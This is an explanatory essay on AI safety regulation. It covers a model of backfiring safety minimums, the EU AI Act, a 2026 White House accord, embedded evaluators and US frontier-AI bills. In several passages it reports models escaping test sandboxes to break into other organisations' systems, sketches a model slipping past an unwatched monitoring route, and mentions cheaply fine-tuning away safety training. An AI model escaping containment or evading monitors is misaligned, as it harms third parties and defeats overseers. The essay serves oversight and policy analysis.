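In the paper's model, a producer makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for one use, such as health care. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the producer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both. The producer then raises performance and safety from zero to *a* and *s*, and the specialist raises them further to *A* and *S*. The firms sell the product and split the revenue, with a fraction *k* going to the producer. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing.

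In the simplest case, each unit of performance or safety in the finished product adds 1 to revenue, and the firms' profits are

Producer: *k*(*A* + *S*) − *a*² − *s*²

Specialist: (1 − *k*)(*A* + *S*) − (*A* − *a*)² − (*S* − *s*)²

Because a firm's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, each further improvement costs more than the last, and two firms sharing the work spend less in total than one firm doing it all. Performance and safety have separate costs here, so the rest of this example considers only safety.

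Solving the model starts with the last move, which is the specialist's. An extra unit of safety earns the specialist 1 − *k*, but costs more the more it has already added. The specialist stops when the two are equal, after adding (1 − *k*)/2. If the firms share revenue equally, it adds 0.25, however much the producer has done. The producer can predict this, so it knows that each unit of its own work will make the finished product one unit safer. By the same reasoning, it stops at *k*/2, which is also 0.25. The product's final safety level is 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

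### How a weak minimum lowers safety

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to bring the finished product to a safety level of at least 0.4, below its current 0.5. If the producer does no safety work, the specialist can no longer stop after adding 0.25. It has to reach 0.4 or abandon the product, and it prefers to reach 0.4 because that still leaves a small profit. The producer then gets half the revenue, or 0.2, without spending anything on safety. This is more than the 0.1875 it had before, so it stops its safety work and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

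Under the rule, the specialist has to make up for safety work that the producer skips. Without it, that work would be missing from the product and the producer would lose revenue. In this example, every minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the producer would lose more revenue by stopping its safety work than it would save.

The table shows what happens under different rules when the firms share revenue equally. The first and last rows are examples from the paper, and the others are calculated from its formulas.

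| Minimum safety | Producer's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Producer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the producer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the producer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

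In the paper's more hopeful result, shown in the last row, suitable minimums for both firms double the product's safety and raise both profits by a third. The firms could not achieve this by promising each other to work harder. If the producer contributed its 0.5 first, the specialist would earn a profit of 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.31 by contributing only its usual 0.25. That would leave the producer with a profit of 0.13, less than it makes with no deal, so it would not go first. The law works as a commitment device because it lets each firm rely on the other's contribution.

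Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. But the producer does even better if the regulator sets a high minimum for the specialist alone. The product is just as safe as when both firms have minimums, but the producer does less than a third of the work, and the specialist makes no profit. A developer that urges governments to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models may have good arguments, but in this model it also stands to gain financially.

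Setting minimum safety levels for both firms is not enough if the minimums are too low. With minimums of 0.1 for the producer and 0.45 for the specialist, the producer stops at 0.1 and the product ends up at 0.45. A rule for the producer alone never backfires in the theoretical model.

### When the result holds

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both firms part of the revenue, some weak minimum backfires. The range of minimums that backfire widens as the producer's share grows. In the example above, it runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the producer gets 20 per cent, and from roughly 0.3 to 0.5 if it gets 80 per cent. Letting the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule does not remove the problem. In the paper's own example, with a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, the producer then cuts its work only from 0.25 to 0.245, but it takes 88 per cent of the revenue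 and leaves the specialist with no profit. Final safety still falls to 0.49.

The proof also assumes that costs rise with the square of the work and that, without a rule, both firms would put some effort into safety as well as performance. The second assumption holds unless safety work makes performance much more expensive. In that case, the firms may neglect safety altogether, leaving no safety work for a weak rule to remove. The paper's guarantee that suitable minimums benefit both firms also requires that safety work not make performance much cheaper. If it does, the firms may already have enough reason to do safety work, and doing more may not benefit them.

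I would most question the assumption that safety efforts add up, which means that the specialist can make up for anything the producer leaves out and cannot make the model less safe than it was on arrival. In practice, the specialist may be unable to find a flaw hidden deep in a model. A producer that skipped the work of finding such flaws would then leave the product less safe and lose revenue, so it would have less reason to skip it. Backfiring is therefore mainly a danger for work that either firm could do. The paper also notes that adapting a model to improve its performance can weaken its safety, which is a reason to have a rule for the specialist as well.

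A minimum safety standard that is strong at first can become weak. Suppose a minimum of 0.8 for the specialist raises final safety from 0.5 to 0.8. If customers later pay twice as much for safety, the firms would reach 1.0 without any rule. Under the old minimum, however, the producer does better by stopping its safety work, and the product stays at 0.8. A regulator would have to keep raising the minimum as ordinary practice improved.

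A weak rule for one use can also make other products less safe, because they share an underlying model. If the producer in the example served ten equal markets, and the regulator set a minimum for one of them about 2 per cent below its current safety level, the producer's best response would be to cut its safety work by a tenth. The regulated product would become 2 per cent less safe, and the nine unregulated ones 9 per cent less safe.

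These results do not show that any real law has backfired. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer wrote that the model is "not a measure of any existing law". The model also includes only one developer. If there were several, a developer that reduced its basic safety work might lose downstream firms to a competitor, a possibility the paper leaves to future research.

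### What the EU AI Act requires of each firm

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on firms at each stage. Most of these duties concern procedures such as testing and record-keeping, so they match the model's numerical minimums only loosely.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give downstream firms enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, acceptable uses, instructions for building it into a product, and the kind of data the provider trained it on. The Act's list of minimum contents does not include the results of safety tests. (Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation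 duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.)

A model poses systemic risk if it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which covers the leading developers' main models. Their providers must also

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to regulators
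- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The code of practice that accompanies these duties focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI reported its models' break-in at Hugging Face to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models.

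A downstream firm can become a model provider if it changes a model enough, because the Act recognises that a modified model can count as a new one. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) complained in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that it was unclear when a change would make the firm a provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the firm would have to use more than 10²⁵ on its changes. Even then, its duties as a provider would cover only those changes.

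Hardly any downstream firm will reach that threshold, which spares small companies a lot of paperwork. But computing power is a poor measure of the danger a modification creates. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. A firm could do the same, even by accident, with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model.

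Separate duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort emergency patients or form part of a medical device. The firm that sells such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions and put competent people in charge of it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but the EU postponed them in July because the technical standards and national bodies that firms needed in order to comply were not ready (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments are now in force, and the European Parliament gives the new dates for high-risk systems. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* notes that the duties of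 model providers were not postponed. Neither was the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | In force since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
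| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products that already have their own safety laws | Start on 2 August 2028 |

The Commission has also been able to fine model providers since August 2026. For the next year or more, the Act will therefore regulate frontier developers more heavily than most firms that build on their models. In Laufer and colleagues' model, regulating the producer first is safer.

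### A chatbot for hospital patients

Suppose a software vendor fine-tunes a frontier model into a chatbot. A hospital offers it to patients, who ask about their medicines and whether they need to see a doctor. Because the vendor intends the chatbot to guide treatment, it is a medical device under EU law, and an outside body will normally have to approve it before the vendor can sell it. The EU AI Act will also treat it as high-risk from August 2028.

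| Party | Main duties in December 2026 | Duties the Act adds in August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents, give the vendor documentation | Agree in writing with the vendor on the information and technical access it needs |
| Vendor | Show under medical device law that the chatbot is safe and works, monitor it after sale, tell patients that it is an AI | Manage AI-specific risks, check data, build in record-keeping and human oversight |
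| Hospital | Help staff learn about AI, protect patients' data, meet its ordinary duty of care | Assign competent people to oversee the chatbot, keep its logs, report problems and stop using it if it becomes dangerous |

The EU may drop some of the 2028 duties for medical devices. The July amendments let the Commission limit requirements in the Act where a product's own safety law gives equal protection.

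The developer must test mainly for disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A chatbot telling one patient to take a double dose is probably not a systemic risk. For ordinary medical errors like this, the developer owes the vendor little more than information, while the vendor has to show that the product is safe. This resembles a rule that applies only to the specialist. Medical device law probably demands more safety than the market would. If the model is right, the law therefore makes the chatbot safer but lets the developer leave most of the work to the vendor.

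When the developer updates its model, it could introduce a fault that neither it nor the vendor catches. Suppose the new version is more inclined to agree with users, and once in 10,000 conversations a patient talks it into approving a dangerous dose. If the vendor tests the new version on 2,000 conversations, it has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no such answer. A hospital with 50,000 conversations a year should expect five such answers a year. The developer could find the fault much more easily by pooling results from hundreds of vendors, but privacy rules and contracts may stop it from reading patients' conversations. The Act also does not clearly require it to look for this kind of error. The developer has to keep its documentation current, but the vendor could receive everything on the Act's list without learning that the model had become easier to persuade.

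The vendor can protect itself by staying on the old version until the developer retires it, and by negotiating for test results and advance notice of changes. A small vendor may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. The written agreement that the Act will require in 2028 should help, but it will not remove the difference in bargaining power.

Another gap can arise because whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. If the vendor sells the chatbot as a source of "general health information", it may avoid both medical device law and the high-risk duties, even though patients will still ask about doses. If the hospital then uses the chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, the hospital has changed the chatbot's purpose. Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital could take on the duties of a provider, although it has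 no access to the model and may have no engineers to test it.

Regulators also divide the work, with the AI Office supervising the frontier model and national authorities supervising the vendor and the hospital. After a patient is harmed, the national authority may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the original model or in the vendor's changes. It can ask the AI Office to help it get information about the model, but that takes time, and other hospitals may be using chatbots with the same fault in the meantime.

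### Who should do more of the work

One argument for putting most duties on the developer is that there are far fewer developers than vendors. If five developers supply 5,000 vendors, a regulator can inspect the five closely but could never do the same for all the vendors. A developer can also fix a flaw once for everyone, and it has the money, specialists and access to the model's training that a vendor lacks. Tsoy's model gives another reason, predicting that suppliers of AI models will invest too little in safety even without a rule that encourages them to leave the work to others.

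Downstream firms, on the other hand, know how people will use the product. The vendor can test the chatbot on the medicines the hospital actually prescribes and in the languages its patients speak, and the hospital can have a pharmacist check risky answers. No developer could foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer given too much responsibility for what others do may restrict its model too heavily. The model might refuse all questions about doses, for instance, which would protect the developer but make the chatbot much less useful to patients.

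The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify the harm precisely and find the actor best placed to prevent it. Laufer replies in Fast Company Middle East that looking for a single best-placed actor is the wrong approach, because a rule for one firm changes what the others do. The institute's advice works well for tasks that only one party can do. Only the developer can protect the original model from theft or remove dangerous knowledge during training, and only a hospital can decide which nurse responds when its chatbot raises an alarm.

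Laufer's objection applies to the work in between, such as making sure the model gets common drug facts right and does not give in to a persistent patient. Either the developer or the vendor could do much of this, so placing a duty on one gives the other a reason to do less. Minimum standards for both would help if they are high enough and the regulator can check whether each firm has met its own.

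Williams and colleagues would first require the developer to reduce the risks from modifications, for example by limiting how far customers can fine-tune a model. They would add duties for downstream firms only where those firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That order makes sense for catastrophic misuse, where one careless modification could undo the developer's safeguards. For the hospital, a more useful rule would require the developer to test every new version on a common set of medical questions, reach a required score before offering it for medical use, and give vendors the results before withdrawing the old version.

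## The White House accord and outside evaluators inside companies

A minimum safety standard does little unless someone checks that companies meet it. In the United States, the federal government has so far left most of that checking to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

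The companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and after several of them had lost control of models during tests. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

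### The four layers

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, follows its wording closely. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models must set up four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
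2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, though Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day, and promised to take the steps whether or not that happens.

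### How banks divide the same work

Banks have long used a similar arrangement called the three lines of defence. Loan officers and traders take risks to make money. A separate risk department limits what they can do and can refuse a deal. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, so an executive whose department they criticise cannot easily suppress the findings.

The collapse of Barings in 1995 shows why different people need to do the jobs. Nick Leeson traded for the bank in Singapore and also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, which let him hide his losses. By the time managers in London found out, the losses had reached £827 million, more than the bank could survive.

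Having separate staff monitor risk is not always enough to control it. A US Senate investigation found that a group of JPMorgan traders in London breached their risk limits more than 330 times in four months in early 2012. The risk staff saw the breaches, but the bank mostly let the trading continue and in some cases raised the limits. It lost over $6 billion. American and British regulators then fined it about $920 million, which gave other banks a reason to take their limits seriously.

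Unlike the banking model, the accord makes one internal team responsible for both finding and repairing faults. A bank's internal auditors do not repair the faults they find, because they would later have to judge their own repairs. The accord also has no counterpart to the government examiners who can enter a bank, demand its records and punish it.

### One failed safeguard

Suppose a developer tests its models' hacking skills in 400 sealed environments. A software update accidentally opens a route to the internet in eight of them. A monitoring program is meant to raise an alarm when a model sends data outside, but it does not watch the new route. One of the models finds the route and breaks into another company's server.

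| Who | How they should notice | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the tests | An alarm, or unusual network traffic | Stop the tests and close the route |
| Internal checking team | Stage harmless escapes and see whether the alarm goes off | Press for a repair, with whatever authority executives have given them |
| Outside auditor | Repeat those staged escapes in a sample of environments | Report the fault |
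| Board committee | Reports from the other three | Order the chief executive to make the repair |

The layers protect the company only if they do not all depend on the same information. If each of the first three would miss a fault one time in five, and they work independently, all three will miss it less than one time in a hundred. But if the internal team and the auditor only read the monitoring program's records, they will miss any fault the program misses, so all three will miss it one time in five. They may also check less carefully because they know others are checking, like the reviewers in Cheng's work on redundancy.

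Now suppose everyone has noticed the fault, but the repair would delay a product by two weeks and the chief executive wants to go ahead. Of the four layers, only the board committee can overrule the chief executive. If the committee sides with the chief executive, the accord gives nobody else the power to compel a repair.

How much a committee will resist depends on who chooses the directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta and can replace its board. OpenAI's safety committee is in a stronger position because the company agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025 that the committee could halt a release. Those officials can therefore object if OpenAI removes that power.

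A New York Times report on the day of the signing showed why internal warnings may need such support. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the Times had seen emails in which OpenAI executives pushed for faster testing, and it reported that they had ignored staff concerns about security months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. On that account, OpenAI staff had noticed the danger but could not make the company act on it.

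### What the accord leaves out

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it and names no one to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would be on it. The Federal Trade Commission can punish companies that deceive customers, and might treat a broken public promise as deception. But Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

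The accord also does not define an adequate audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify who may act as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both satisfy the accord with audits of very different quality. In the example above, an auditor who examines 30 of the 400 environments at random has a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the eight faulty ones, while an auditor who examines 150 has a 98 per cent chance.

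Desai also worries about a firm that helps to design a developer's controls and then audits them, or that agrees to leave the biggest risks out of its review. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties, publish their methods and submit to outside checks of their work. Her company, Schellman, sells AI audits and would gain if customers demanded accredited auditors, but the problem she describes is real. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit and requiring an independent committee of the board to hire the auditor. The accord creates such a committee but does not make it responsible for hiring the auditor.

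The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could double its rate of progress and still comply fully, provided its controls worked. This makes the accord easy for rivals to sign, but it does not restrain the competition that, in Gan's model, causes most of the danger.

### Whether companies can police themselves

David Sacks, who had dared the companies earlier that month to slow down without waiting for a law, welcomed the accord. He wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump argued that the models are so complex that it is "very hard"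 for outsiders to get into them.

This approach has some merit, because developers know their own models best and can change their procedures in weeks. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that technical progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus on new ones was "elusive". If the only alternative in September was nothing, the accord was better. But Trump's point about complexity is a reason to give outsiders more time and access, and his accord already requires outsiders to assess whether companies' controls work.

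Critics mainly object that the accord does not change companies' incentive to rush. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that Americans bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. He called for legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that drive those decisions. Pascal is right if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in an assurance game, a promise helps only if rivals can check it, and the accord sends audit reports to a company's own board, not to its rivals.

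Even some of the signatories saw the accord as incomplete. Amodei called it "a start", and so did Zuckerberg.

### The record of the 2023 commitments

American companies had made similar promises to the White House before. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments. These included testing models before release, partly with outside experts, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* described the commitments as a critical step towards responsible AI. Nine more companies joined over the following year. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that those commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

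In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score all sixteen companies against detailed criteria based on the eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

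The study measured what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. The scores also do not measure how much the promises changed companies' behaviour, because some companies would have tested their models anyway. But rivals and customers have only the public evidence, and two years after the first companies signed, outsiders could not tell from it whether most of the companies protected their models from theft.

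### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator embedded in a company could supply the missing evidence. Most outside testers have worked with a model for a few weeks before release, sending it questions much as a customer would. An evaluator with an employee's access can also read internal records and question staff.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators. METR had begun its work at Anthropic a month earlier. The table compares that work with METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, a more conventional test.

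| | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR's evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | The model, some records of its reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions |
| Publication | METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text |
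| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None |
| Who could end the access | Anthropic | OpenAI |

METR is funded by donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it still needs companies' permission to do its work, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. Much of the answer depends on whether an evaluator can publish findings a company dislikes without losing access.

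A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence that auditors report more honestly when the firm they inspect does not choose or pay them. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show which mattered most, and pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

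AI companies could copy parts of this. Random assignment would be difficult, because few organisations have the skill to evaluate a frontier model. A central fund would be easy to finance, since ten evaluators at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million per company, which is trivial compared with Anthropic's revenue. Evaluators would also need a fixed term that the company could not cut short.

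Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, is a partial precedent. Meta pays for it through a trust whose money it cannot take back, and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts, but not its broader recommendations. That exception would be a serious weakness in an AI company, where one dangerous model matters far more than one post and the broader recommendations might be what prevents a disaster. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience on the board to ask what effective oversight of AI would require.

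### The redactions and the dismissals

METR's autumn reports on Anthropic are a fair test of whether an evaluator can be independent without these protections. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much the company's research had accelerated. An evaluator that cared only about being invited back would probably have been gentler.

But Anthropic decided what readers could see. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the report, and Anthropic's reason, that the evidence could help other developers go faster, is plausible. A company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, though, and readers could not tell the difference. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator, bound by the same duty of secrecy, read the full report and state publicly whether the redactions changed its meaning.

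Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

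Both accounts could be partly true. A company whose models can break into other systems needs strict rules about who sees what, and even a well-meant disclosure can be unsafe. Outsiders cannot judge whether the firings were fair without knowing what the researchers sent to METR and whether OpenAI has punished similar lapses that did not involve an evaluator.

The effect on other employees may be similar either way. After October, staying silent looks safer to an engineer who knows that a safety test was faulty but is unsure whether the rules allow telling METR. OpenAI could reduce the fear of speaking up by publishing rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and through which channel, and by agreeing to notify the evaluator before disciplining anyone over contact with it. Until a company does something like this, an evaluator should not treat silence from its staff as evidence that nothing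 is wrong.

### Checking a rival's promise

Embedded evaluators could also let rivals rely on each other's promises. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an evaluator would need records of which employees and AI agents used the new model and for what. Some cases would require judgement, since the same experiment can serve both safety and capability research. A postponed training run is easier to check, because training a frontier model occupies a huge number of chips for weeks. The evaluator would have to check rented chips as well as the company's own.

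The evaluator could then tell other developers only whether the company had kept its promise. They would learn nothing about how its models work, so the check would not help them catch up.

An evaluator inside a company can give a rival enough assurance without catching every broken promise. In the assurance game at the start of this account, developer A takes care only if it is more than two thirds sure that B will. Suppose A initially thinks B is as likely to break its promise as to keep it, and an evaluator inside B catches 80 per cent of broken promises and never makes a false accusation. In 100 such cases, B keeps its promise in 50 and breaks it without being caught in 10. If the evaluator reports no breach, A can therefore be 83 per cent sure of B (50 out of 60), which is enough. If the evaluator catches only 40 per cent, B breaks its promise without being caught in 30 cases, and A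 can be only about 63 per cent sure (50 out of 80). In this example, the evaluator has to catch more than half of all breaches to make taking care A's best choice, as long as A expects B to go on behaving as it has.

That is an encouragingly easy standard to meet, but every leading developer would have to let in an evaluator. Musk and Hassabis made no such promise on the day Amodei's essay appeared, but their companies have since signed the accord and so have an obligation to the public to bring in an outside auditor. The six signatories could agree at their regular meetings that these auditors will also check any delay a company has announced and publish the result. Each company would still choose its own speed, which should carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down.

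## State laws, federal bills and liability for harm

The White House accord binds only the companies that signed it, and they face no penalty for breaking it. A law can bind every developer, which can lower the cost of being careful. Suppose six weeks of extra testing costs a developer $20 million in staff and computing, plus $200 million in sales lost to a rival that skips the tests, for a total of $220 million. If a law requires both developers to test, neither loses those sales to the other, and each pays only the $20 million.

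The law works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. If a developer's rival ran the tests, the developer would gain $220 million by skipping them. If it had an even chance of getting caught, only a fine of more than $440 million would deter it. The largest fine for a single violation in the three American state laws on frontier AI is $3 million, which Anthropic took in about every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Fines this small can still enforce duties that cost little to perform, such as publication, which is most of what these laws require.

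### Three state laws

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He signed a milder successor, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 became the model for the other state laws. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor proposed rewriting her state's RAISE Act in almost the same words as SB 53, and that legislators then won back a few stronger provisions. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

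| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | The same | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
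| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The laws concern catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. None of the three laws covers a case in which a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to one patient.

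SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises more binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California has a similar rule. These reports cover the right subject, because hidden capabilities can undermine pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the reports go to officials, so a rival deciding whether to slow down will not see them.

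The incident rules have a larger gap, because California counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's models hurt no one when they broke into Hugging Face, so that clause would not have covered the break-in, even though regulators most need warnings of that kind.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this date would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement, but Illinois later adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028.

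### Who could stop a dangerous model

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, but the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let the federal government stop a release. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed it still in committee in September.

The bill's requirements increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a framework and an annual audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to hire an independent verification organisation, an assessor licensed by the Commerce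 Department that could see their unredacted records at any time.

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under that test, a more useful model could pass with a higher catastrophic risk, so the standard could loosen as AI improves. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend its development, release or internal use.

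Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning the developer if the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, but the secretary can renew it on new findings. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, about 5 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue.

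Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make a model harder to block. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

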